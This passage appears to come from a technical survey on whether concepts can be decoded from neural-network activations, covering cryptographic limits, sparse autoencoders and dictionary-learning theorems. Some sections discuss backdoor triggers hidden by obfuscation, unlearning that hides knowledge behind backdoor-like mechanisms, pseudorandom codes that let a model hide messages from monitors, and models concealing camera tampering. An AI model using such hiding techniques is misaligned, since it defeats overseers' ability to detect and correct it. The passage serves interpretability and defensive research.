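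Better training methods can help networks learn modular addition. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) studies adding several numbers modulo q, which is parity when q = 2. With 100,000 examples, an earlier method failed completely in one version of the task, while the paper's method reached 89.1 per cent accuracy for eight numbers modulo 31.

None of this supports Marshall and Kirchner's expectation that networks could very likely learn the discrete exponential for large numbers. A modulus of 100 has 7 binary digits, while cryptographic moduli have around 2,000. At the rate in *SALSA*, a 64-bit modulus would require more than 10²⁰ examples, and a 2,048-bit modulus about 10⁶¹⁷. A 7-bit code is also easy to decode, because a decoder can try every exponent.

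These experiments don't rule out learning at cryptographic size. Repeated squaring breaks the task into a few thousand multiplications, each made up of simple operations on digits. A network might learn one step at a time if its training data included the intermediate results, whereas Africa and colleagues trained theirs on final answers. But ordinary text rarely contains such worked calculations for 2,048-bit numbers, so a language model would be unlikely to learn them unless someone trained it to.

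Gradient descent can also hide information in less drastic ways. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge behind mechanisms similar to a backdoor instead of removing it. The models gave fewer correct answers, but studying individual neurons helped the researchers work out how the methods had hidden the knowledge.

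## Whether a network that uses a concept supplies its own decoder

There is a general argument that any concept a network acts on can be decoded quickly from its activations. Suppose a language model refuses harmful requests. After any given layer, its activations must contain enough information for the remaining layers to produce a refusal when a request is harmful. Those layers run quickly, so running them and checking for a refusal is a fast way to decode whether the request is harmful, or at least whether the model classifies it as harmful.

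Let h be the activations after a given layer, F the function that the remaining layers compute, and R a quick test of the network's output. If R(F(h)) equals the value of a concept on every input, then computing R(F(h)) decodes the concept from h. Apart from the test, this takes less time than running the whole network once.

Here h must include everything the remaining layers receive. In a transformer, these layers also use activations from earlier positions in the text, so a concept may be decodable from the activations at all these positions together but not from a single activation vector.

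If no fast algorithm can predict a concept from h better than guessing, then no fast test of the output can either, because applying F to h and then running the test would be such an algorithm. Marshall and Kirchner's discrete-exponential network is an example. Nothing after its final layer uses x, so the hardness proof concerns information that the network can no longer use.

### Acting on a concept without extracting it

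A concept can influence the output even though no later layer extracts it. Suppose a network classifies two texts as matching if both are in French or neither is. One of its layers stores gʳ mod p for a random r, and one bit per text that is 1 for French. If r is in the upper half of its range, the layer flips both bits before storing them.

The later layers only have to compare the two bits, because flipping both doesn't change whether they are equal. But decoding whether the first text is in French requires determining whether r is in the upper half, which no fast decoder can do under the usual cryptographic assumptions. So although the output depends on the language of each text, the later layers supply a decoder only for whether the bits match.

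A network may also use only part of what it stores. If it stores a customer's exact age but uses only whether the customer is over 18, its later layers supply a decoder for "over 18" but not for the exact age.

A network can even behave as if it used a concept that no part of it computes. Paul Christiano's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test picks a random number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes and almost every other number fails, so a network that ran this test would appear to act on whether n is prime. But rare non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 is divisible by 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1. The network gives the same output for 561 as for a prime,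 so running its later layers doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by using the fact that the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1. Modulo 561, 2²⁸⁰ is 1, but its square root 2¹⁴⁰ is 67, so 561 can't be prime. Christiano pointed out that mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found a reliable fast test in the 1970s, and that there is no obvious way to turn the first into the second automatically.

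The safety concern is again a model that predicts reassuring camera images whether or not someone has tampered with the cameras. If no fast algorithm could tell the two cases apart, both interpretability and training on perfect labels would fail. For every function Christiano knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, there was a known fast way to distinguish them. But he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

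### Information that nothing uses

The argument from later layers doesn't apply to concepts that those layers don't use, although such concepts may still be easy to decode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftover information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. A successful probe therefore isn't evidence that the network uses a concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

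*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model chose the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. The right answer could therefore be decoded quickly, even though the network's own output step didn't decode it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly when given factual statements. They split its activations into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and by how strongly the model's preference for "True" responded to small changes in the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.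 The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 13.0% |
| 54 features high in both rankings | 26.9% |
| Features high only in the probe's ranking | 6.1% |
| Random features | 1.0% |

Much of what the probe read therefore had little effect on the answers, though removing the features that only the probe ranked highly still changed six times as many answers as removing random features. The autoencoder also reconstructed the activations imperfectly, with a normalised squared error of 0.21. Removing the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False" and didn't make the answers more accurate, which shows that these features influence the output but not that they represent truth.

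### Codes that look random without a key

Each network may have a fast decoder even if there is no fast way to find it, as with public-key encryption. In *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton drew the same distinction for algorithms that identify the mechanism behind a model's output.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs codes for which this gap is extreme. No fast algorithm can distinguish the codewords from random strings of bits without a secret key, even after seeing many codewords. Decoding with the key is fast and still works after noise has flipped some of the bits. The basic version carries no message beyond "this is a codeword", but the paper also shows how to extend it to longer messages.

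The key is a list of parity checks that each involve only a few bits, as in the low-density codes that engineers use. The designer draws these checks at random and then computes a table G whose columns all satisfy them. To produce a codeword, the encoder adds up a random selection of the columns modulo 2 and flips a small share of the bits. The decoder counts how many checks fail. If each check involves t bits and a share η of the bits has flipped, a check fails with probability

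½ − ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ

For t = 10 and η = 5 per cent, this is about 33 per cent. Out of 10,000 checks, about 3,260 fail on a codeword and about 5,000 on a random string, so a threshold of 4,000 separates them.

Someone without the key would have to find the checks. A million-bit codeword has about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten bits, far too many to try. If G is public, linear algebra quickly produces checks that the columns of G satisfy, but these typically involve about half of all the bits, so even a little noise makes each check fail half the time, just as it would on a random string.

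The proof of security assumes that learning parity with noise, the binary relative of learning with errors, is hard. It also needs either a stronger version of this assumption or a second assumption, that nobody can quickly detect a sparse check planted in an otherwise random table. A reviewer pointed out that the second assumption was false for the parameters in an early version of the paper. Christ and Gunn changed the parameters and kept their results.

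These codes are another example of redundancy that doesn't make information readable, since they can correct errors yet look like noise to any fast algorithm without the key. But they may require specific structure. Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025) proved that standard generic methods can't use some common cryptographic tools, such as random functions, to build binary versions that tolerate noise, although one-way functions are enough if each symbol can take many values. Nobody has shown that ordinary training finds such a code.

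### When the key is in the weights

If a network's later layers decode a pseudorandom code, the key must be somewhere in the weights. Researchers with access to the weights can run those layers to decode it, and may be able to read the key directly. For example, a neuron that computed one of the parity checks might have ten large incoming weights and a million zeros. The codewords would still look random to someone who saw only the activations, but the security proof doesn't apply to someone who has the key.

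But the key doesn't have to be in the network that writes the code. In the public-key version, encoding requires only G, so a network could write a hidden message that only another program, with the key, could read. Christ and Gunn describe such a scheme for hiding messages in a language model's text. Information that a network never uses may therefore still matter, and the argument from later layers doesn't apply to it.

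A key can also be in the weights in a form that nobody can recognise. Cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble programs so that no fast algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs with the same behaviour. This is called indistinguishability obfuscation. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study hidden triggers. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and changes the function so that its output differs on the trigger but on almost no other inputs. A defender then receives either the original function and a random input, or the changed function and the trigger. The defender gets a full description of the function and has to say which case it is.

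Under cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can win reliably if the function can be any program of polynomial size. For any particular changed function, a decoder for "this input is the trigger" is trivial, since it only has to compare the input with one stored string, but finding that string is hard. Although the function acts on the trigger, its output doesn't reveal this, because the same output is normal for other inputs.

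The result covers all programs of polynomial size, but defence is easier for simpler classes. If a fast algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can predict what the original function would output and compare this with the actual output. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, one defence takes no longer than running the tree once. The difficulty of detection in trained networks depends on which of these classes they resemble, and the theorems don't establish which.

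### What labels make cheap

A linear decoder is easy to find from labelled examples. A linear probe for a layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 weights and a threshold. If some choice of these numbers classifies all the labelled examples correctly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, whatever else the layer stores.

The number of labels needed is also manageable. Christiano and colleagues use a theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which says that m − 1 labelled examples are enough to predict a further label with an error rate of at most

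VC/m

where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. For linear rules on 4,096 neurons it is 4,097, so about 82,000 examples are enough for an error rate of 5 per cent. This holds for any distribution of inputs, provided that a perfect linear rule exists.

Small nonlinear probes also take little compute to train. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 of them in about 50 minutes on an H200 graphics chip, or under 2.5 seconds each. Half of these were controls that measured how well a probe could score without reading the concept from the activations. Without the controls, the study would have wrongly counted one task as decodable in all six models it tested. Some nonlinear decoders are still hard to find, since labeled examples don't help break public-key encryption.

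Labels require someone who can judge whether the concept applies. People can label whether a text is in French, but they may not be able to tell whether a model's plan would deceive them, and they can't label a concept they have never thought of. Without labels, researchers have to find feature directions from the activations alone, or use the network's own computations to learn what it represents.

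### Searching for explanations during training

Christiano proposed an approach of the latter kind in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, also from 2022. ARC would first define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, so that a computer could check one. Finding explanations would be a search problem, like training. The explanations wouldn't have to be short or understandable to people, but they would have to be specific enough to distinguish "the camera shows a face because someone is there" from "the camera shows a face because someone tampered with it".

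The hope is that searching for an explanation is no harder than training the model. If an explanation never needs more parameters than the model it explains, a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the model. If training is instead a local search, which changes the model in small steps, each step would have to change the explanation no more than it changes the model. Christiano thought it plausible that an argument for local search would extend to gradient descent, which is more complicated to analyse.

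He also explained that this simple version fails because an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for a correlation between distant cells may be a particular moving pattern of 250 cells. However, the pattern can cause a strong correlation only if it often appears by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it. Christiano's revised conjecture was that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

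*Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations* (2025), by a former ARC researcher, raises further problems. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned a theory that connects them. A search for the best explanation might use all its compute deriving Newton's laws and never reach the facts that matter for safety. The search would have to be limited to explanations the model itself relies on, and the researcher saw no good plan for doing this.

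In a 2026 reply to the post, a researcher who had returned to ARC described a different plan, in which the explanation would cover the structure of the whole network instead of particular behaviours. It would have roughly as many parameters as the network, and facts about the outside world would be learned separately from data. By then ARC had also adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

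Obfuscation is one reason to build the explanation during training instead of afterwards. In a later ARC post, one researcher argues that extracting everything a finished model has learned would be infeasible in the worst case, but that an observer could record each new piece of structure as it formed during training. The researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it this way.

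### Features of the activations and features of the model

Most current methods analyse a layer's activations after training, without considering what later layers do with them. Chughtai and Bushnaq, in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that such methods are likely to find features of the activations, which describe patterns in the data passing through the layer, instead of features of the model, which the network's computations use.

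In one of their examples, a layer of ten neurons computes an approximation of x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten activations, so only one direction matters, but it can't be identified from the activations alone. A smaller example shows how a method can pick the wrong direction. Two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them to get the absolute value of x. The difference between the two activations is x itself, which the network never uses. If x is normally distributed around 0, about 73 per cent of the variance is along the difference direction and only 27 per cent is along the sum direction. Principal component analysis would therefore rank the unused direction first, and a linear probe would recover x perfectly.

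Sparsity can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn one feature for each of the four combinations, because that keeps only one feature active at a time instead of two. It would reconstruct the activations well, but its features would not be the separate colour and shape features that later layers use.

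*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) provides some experimental support for the objection. A random transformer hasn't learned any concepts, so if its sparse-autoencoder features get automated scores similar to those from a trained transformer, a good score is weak evidence that the features are part of the model's computation.

The missing information is available in the rest of the network. In the absolute-value example, the gradient of the output with respect to the two activations is (1, 1) on every input, which is the direction the next layer uses. In deeper networks the gradient changes from input to input, so finding the features takes more work. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest analysing several layers together, using gradients, or decomposing the weights directly, but they doubt that any published method handles all their examples.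 In the comments on the post, one researcher reported that a related gradient-based method was brittle and very difficult to train.

The objection is weaker if the aim is only to read a concept. A reader of the post replied that knowing a network represents "red" and "square" is useful even if the extracted features are combinations such as "red square". A decoder can still recover the value of "red" without loss by adding the readings for "red square" and "red circle".

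## Whether feature directions can be found from activations alone

Researchers who have no labels must find a layer's feature directions from a large sample of its activation vectors. Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for this, but they often return wrong directions, even in tests where researchers know the true ones. There are three possible reasons:

- The sample doesn't determine the directions, because different dictionaries explain it equally well.
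- The sample determines the directions, but no fast algorithm can find them.
- A fast algorithm could find them, but sparse autoencoders are too weak.

Finding feature directions from activations alone is computationally hard only if no fast algorithm can do it. A search may also fail because the method is too weak, in which case researchers need a better one, or because the sample doesn't determine the directions, in which case they need other evidence, such as labels or the network's weights.

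### When a sample determines the directions

No sample of activations can determine the dictionary A without some assumption about the features f. For any invertible matrix B, Af equals (AB)(B⁻¹f), so the dictionary AB produces the same activations with feature values B⁻¹f. Assuming that f is sparse rules out most of these alternatives, because B⁻¹f usually has many nonzero entries even when f has few.

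Suppose exactly two features are active at a time. Each pair of feature directions spans a plane, and every activation vector lies in one of these planes. The plane for "French" and "sport" meets the plane for "French" and "music" in a line along the direction for "French", so anyone who could identify the planes could find the feature directions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a general version of this. They assume that h = Af holds exactly, that at most k features are active on any input, and that no feature value is negative. All feature directions have length 1, and for some fixed γ > 0 the dictionary satisfies

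‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2k non-zero values. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry condition, which rules out a second k-sparse explanation in the same dictionary. The features must also be "rich". For every set of k features, the inputs that use only those features must produce so many combinations of values that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

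The theorem compares the true dictionary with any alternative that meets the same γ condition and reconstructs every activation vector exactly. An alternative with the same number of features and the same k must contain the same features as the true one, possibly in a different order. An alternative of any size must use at least k active features on some input, and one with fewer features in total must use at least 2k. Earlier theorems covered only alternatives of the same size and sparsity.

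Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk and invents a single word for the pair. The word saves space until a tree appears alone. Describing that tree then takes two words, the invented one and "nosidewalk", where "tree" would have been enough.

No finite sample can meet the richness condition if k is 2 or more, because each list of feature values lies on one line through the origin, so a finite sample lies on finitely many lines. The condition also requires every set of k features to occur together, which is impossible for some sets, such as any that contains both "entirely in French" and "entirely in German". The theorem is still good evidence that sparse linear codes have no built-in ambiguity, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular sample determines the dictionary.

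The theorem also assumes that h = Af. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argued for this assumption in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify its inputs provably represents the hidden variables behind the data up to a linear map. The conditions include that training finds the best possible solution and that every hidden variable matters for the task. To illustrate this, they added an image network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, but adding the raw pixels didn't work.

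### Dictionaries that are too small

Nobody knows how many features a trained layer has, and the dictionaries that researchers train are probably too small. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these shares over all features except the n most common. A dictionary with n directions contains a close match for every feature with

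pᵢ ≥ C × T(n)

where the constant C depends on how close the match has to be. A small dictionary should therefore contain the most common features, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones.

The theorem assumes that exactly k features are active on every input and that the learned dictionary uses the same k. Whenever one feature is active, each other feature must be inactive with at least some fixed probability, since no method could separate two features that always occur together. The dictionary's reconstruction error must also be within a constant factor of the lowest error possible for a dictionary of its size. The theorem is therefore about what the sample determines, and it doesn't establish whether a fast algorithm can find a dictionary with error that low.

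The guarantee covers few features. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(n) is roughly proportional to 1/n, and only the √(n/C) most common features are covered. Even with C = 1, that is 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, sparse autoencoders recovered a much larger share.

They tested the principle on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into 3,072 and 4,096 numbers respectively. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 directions, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger autoencoder. These matches can't be due to chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have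 a cosine of about 0.02.

Directions could also persist because all the dictionaries were trained on the same texts. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained more dictionaries on different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions had a match in a dictionary from another collection. For principal component analysis, the median share with a match was 1 per cent and the maximum was 15 per cent. The sparse directions therefore depend much less on the particular texts than the principal components do, as the theory predicts.

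Earlier studies found that sparse autoencoders learn partly different features when only the random seed changes. These tests are consistent with that finding because the principle guarantees nothing about rare features. The results cover only the final outputs of two embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest studying the activations inside language models next. A direction can also persist because it reflects a stable pattern in the data, even if the network doesn't use it.

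Features that form hierarchies are a partial exception to uniqueness. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, then for any λ ≥ 0

f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ = (f₁ + λf₂)a₁ + f₂(a₂ − λa₁)

where feature 1 is "animal" and feature 2 is "dog". The right-hand side is an equally sparse explanation with a different direction for "dog". The activations therefore don't determine that direction, although both explanations agree on which inputs mention a dog. A version of the recovery principle for hierarchies guarantees only this agreement.

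Hierarchies also help explain feature splitting, in which general features sometimes disappear as dictionaries grow. For example, Peng and colleagues looked for a feature that is active on words beginning with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words on which the best such feature was active.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
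| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, the dictionary had separate directions for "ab", "ap" and "as", each containing part of the direction for "a". The general feature for "a" returned at the largest size. The dip also disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest one, so the sparsity limit was probably too strict.

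### Training objectives that accept wrong directions

Even if the sampled activations determine the feature directions, the training objective may not favor those directions. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder estimates the feature values from an activation vector, the decoder reconstructs the vector from these estimates, and training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that this error can be zero even when none of the learned directions is correct. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. An autoencoder could have the decoder directions (−1, 2) and (1, −1) and the encoder weights (1, 1) and (2, 1). Its readings are then 1 and 2 for the first feature and 1 and 1 for the second, and both reconstructions are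 exact:

1 × (−1, 2) + 2 × (1, −1) = (1, 0)

1 × (−1, 2) + 1 × (1, −1) = (0, 1)

The sample is unambiguous here because every activation vector lies on one of two lines. The autoencoder goes wrong because it is allowed to use two active readings where one would be enough. If it were limited to one, a single decoder direction would have to reproduce each feature, and only the true directions could do that. This result therefore points to a weak objective, with too loose a sparsity limit.

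Training can also get stuck. In another example from Tang and colleagues, one reading responds to both features and has decoder direction (½, ½), while the other is never active. A better solution exists, but the gradient is zero for both the encoder and the decoder. Researchers often restart such "dead" readings during training, and this example helps explain why that works. Tang and colleagues instead fix some learned directions to ones that researchers already know. This improved recovery, but it requires information from outside the sample.

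In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a more favourable result for autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share the same directions. The true dictionary becomes the only optimum as features become so rare that two almost never occur together. Their proof assumes that the autoencoder has the right number of directions and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. For more common features, they proved only that the true dictionary is one of the optima, assuming that overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons.

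Even when the directions are right, the readings can be wrong because features with opposite directions cancel, as in the one-neuron example from the first section.

### Fast algorithms that provably find the dictionary

The worst-case proofs show that finding the sparsest dictionary is NP-hard, but fast algorithms exist for random features. Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright published one in 2012 for dictionaries with as many features as neurons. It relies on the fact that a probe which reads a single feature returns 0 whenever that feature is absent, while a probe that mixes several features returns 0 less often. The algorithm therefore looks for probes with sparse readings on a sample of activation vectors h₁ to hₙ:

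1. Take one activation vector, or the sum of two, and call it r.
2. Find the weights w that minimise |w·h₁| + … + |w·hₙ| subject to w·r = 1. This is a linear program, and the condition on r rules out the useless answer w = 0.
3. Repeat this for many choices of r, and keep the d sparsest sets of readings that aren't combinations of each other.
4. Treat these readings as the feature values, and solve for the directions with ordinary linear algebra.

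For example, let the sample be (3.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (1.8, 2.4), and let r be the first point. The linear program returns w = (1/3, −1/4), which gives readings of 1, 1/3 and 0 on the three points. The true feature directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and feature 1 has the values 3, 1 and 0. The algorithm has therefore found feature 1's values, divided by 3, without any labels.

Step 2 works because each feature that a probe reads adds to the sum. If features rarely occur together, reading only the feature with the largest value in r gives the smallest sum that satisfies w·r = 1. When many features are active at once, their contributions to a mixed reading partly cancel, so a mixture can give a smaller sum than any single feature. The guarantee holds only up to about √d active features, or 64 for 4,096 neurons, ignoring constants. Ju Sun, Qing Qu and Wright later proved that a different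 fast algorithm works even when a constant fraction of the features is active, so the √d limit is specific to the earlier method.

Superposition requires another approach because the dictionary has more features than neurons. In 2015, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge, Tengyu Ma and Ankur Moitra gave a polynomial-time method for such dictionaries. It begins with a rough guess for each feature's direction. To make a guess, it picks two activation vectors u and v, weights every other activation vector h by (u·h)(v·h), and finds the direction in which the weighted sample varies most. If u and v share exactly one feature, the weights are largest for inputs with that feature, so the result is close to that feature's direction.

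The method then alternates between estimating each feature's value from the overlap of h with that feature's current direction, with small estimates set to zero, and shifting the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. Each round shrinks the remaining error in the directions by a constant factor, down to a small limit. The guarantee holds if the set of active features is random, the directions overlap little, there are at most a constant multiple of d features, and at most about √d/log d of them are active at once.

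The reading step is almost the same computation as a sparse autoencoder's encoder. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its method for training sparse autoencoders, which adapts the encoder's biases, recovers all features if the data follow a particular statistical model.

These algorithms don't contradict NP-hardness. Tillmann's hardness proof and the 2012 algorithm both cover dictionaries with as many features as neurons, but the proof uses samples that encode a max-cut problem. The algorithm's guarantee assumes that features switch on at random, and it allows a small chance of failure. Activations from real text fit neither description, since their features occur in related groups. The algorithms show that unknown directions and superposition don't by themselves make the search hard, but they don't guarantee success on a trained network.

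### Why one step is not enough for exact readings

A sparse autoencoder applies one quick learned rule to every input, whereas basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this gap can't be zero if there are more features than neurons and two or more features can be active at once.

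Their proof, like the proof of the lower bound for linear probes, uses the rank of a table. The table lists the encoder's weighted sums before ReLU for all m features, on m inputs that each activate a single feature with value 1. Its rank is again at most d.

For exact readings, every diagonal entry must be 1, and the others must be 0 or negative so that ReLU removes them. When features i and j are both active, the weighted sums for the two inputs add up, so the sum for feature i is 1 plus the entry that feature j alone produced for it. Because this total must still be 1, that entry must be 0. The same holds for every pair, which means the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank m, which is larger than d, so no encoder of this kind can be exact, even with a bias.

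The theorem requires exact values on every k-sparse input. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it is therefore compatible with earlier proofs that one-step encoders succeed approximately or on most random inputs. The theorem is about reading feature values rather than finding feature directions, although inaccurate readings during training could lead to inaccurate directions.

To measure this effect, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 neurons, with 3 features active at a time. They gave the decoders neither the feature directions nor the feature values, and scored them by average correlation with the true answer. Sparse coding, which solves an optimisation problem for each input, scored more than 10 per cent higher than a sparse autoencoder on the values. On the directions, sparse coding and an autoencoder with a two-layer encoder both scored about 10 per cent higher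 than the sparse autoencoder. Fast methods therefore did better on the same data, which is evidence that the sparse autoencoder was too weak.

The result was less clear for activations from the language model GPT-2. A second model used short descriptions of the learned features to predict when each feature was active. The median score was 0.83 for the two-layer encoder, but about 0.6 for both the sparse autoencoder and an iterative sparse-coding method. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they hadn't tuned the iterative method well.

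### Encoders that work in several steps

Matching pursuit is a simple way to read features in several steps. It picks the direction that overlaps most with the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) and the values 10, 1 and 0. The activation vector is (10, 1, 0), and its overlaps with the three directions are 10, 1 and about 7.3. A one-step encoder that keeps the two largest overlaps would wrongly pick features 1 and 3. Matching pursuit picks feature 1 and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 1, 0), and then correctly picks feature 2.

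Matching pursuit can fail when the values are similar. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, the overlaps with features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 4/3, so the method picks feature 3 first and never removes it.

Vompa built a sparse autoencoder, IHT-SAE, that can correct such mistakes. It starts with a one-step reading, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the activation vector, and uses the difference to adjust all readings at once. It then keeps the k largest readings and repeats the process. On artificial data with 1,024 known features in 128 neurons, this refinement recovered features that one-step encoders could not.

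Vompa also compared the encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active features. The table shows how much of the variation in the activations each autoencoder reproduced, and how much each model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

| Encoder | CLIP, R² | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen, R² | Qwen, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
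| One step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

Both iterative methods helped on CLIP. On Qwen, matching pursuit cut the rise in loss by more than half, while 16 rounds of IHT-SAE made it worse. Vompa's explanation is that a few very large values dominate language-model activations, as in the example with the values 10 and 1, and matching pursuit removes these first. R² doesn't show this difference because it is 0.999 for every encoder. These results show that one-step encoders miss information that a fast decoder can capture, but neither measure shows whether the learned directions are the true ones.

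### Tests with known features

A direct test requires data with known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated an average of 20 at a time. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct feature count and sparsity. In one version, all features were equally common, and in the other, some were thousands of times rarer than others. The table shows the share of true directions that each type recovered.

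| Type | Equally common features | Unequally common features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equally common features, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8, even though it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered nearly all of them from the same kind of data. The sample was therefore enough to determine the directions, and a fast algorithm could find them, so the other three failures came from the method. TopK keeps exactly the 20 largest readings on every input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

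TopK succeeded well outside the guarantees of the 2015 algorithm, with 32 features per neuron and more than √100 = 10 features active at once. Its readings can't have been accurate, because at this density interference is typically almost half as large as a feature's value, but the errors probably averaged out over many inputs. An autoencoder can therefore find the right directions even when its amortisation gap is large.

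In the unequal case, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance and mainly recovered the most common features. This result is harder to interpret because the rarest features were active on only about three inputs in a million, so the sample may have contained too little information about some of them. But TopK recovered at least 34 per cent of the features that each of the other types missed, so much of the other types' failure again came from the method. The tests also left out correlations between features, which real features may have.

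Standard sparse autoencoders sometimes fail to recover concepts because their training ignores information in the activations. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied image models that produce one activation vector for each small patch of a picture. Neighbouring patches often show the same object, but the usual training objective doesn't take into account which patches are neighbours. The researchers added terms that encourage neighbours to share some features while still allowing for local details. On artificial data with known directions, this improved the recovery of concepts in 288 of 300 settings.

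In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Benjamin Wright and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a small language model that had learned chess from written games. They checked whether single learned features matched facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Their coverage score, which takes the best match for each fact and averages over all facts, was 0.48 for the sparse autoencoders and 0.98 for linear probes trained with labels. The facts were thus easy to read from the activations, but the autoencoders often failed to isolate them. This could be a weakness of the method, or the network may build these facts from other features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would score below 1.

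For most language models there is no such list of facts, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on Gemma-2-2B by forcing each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Short descriptions predicted a feature's activity with an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after normal training. But a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, so these dictionaries may have learned a lot about the true features.

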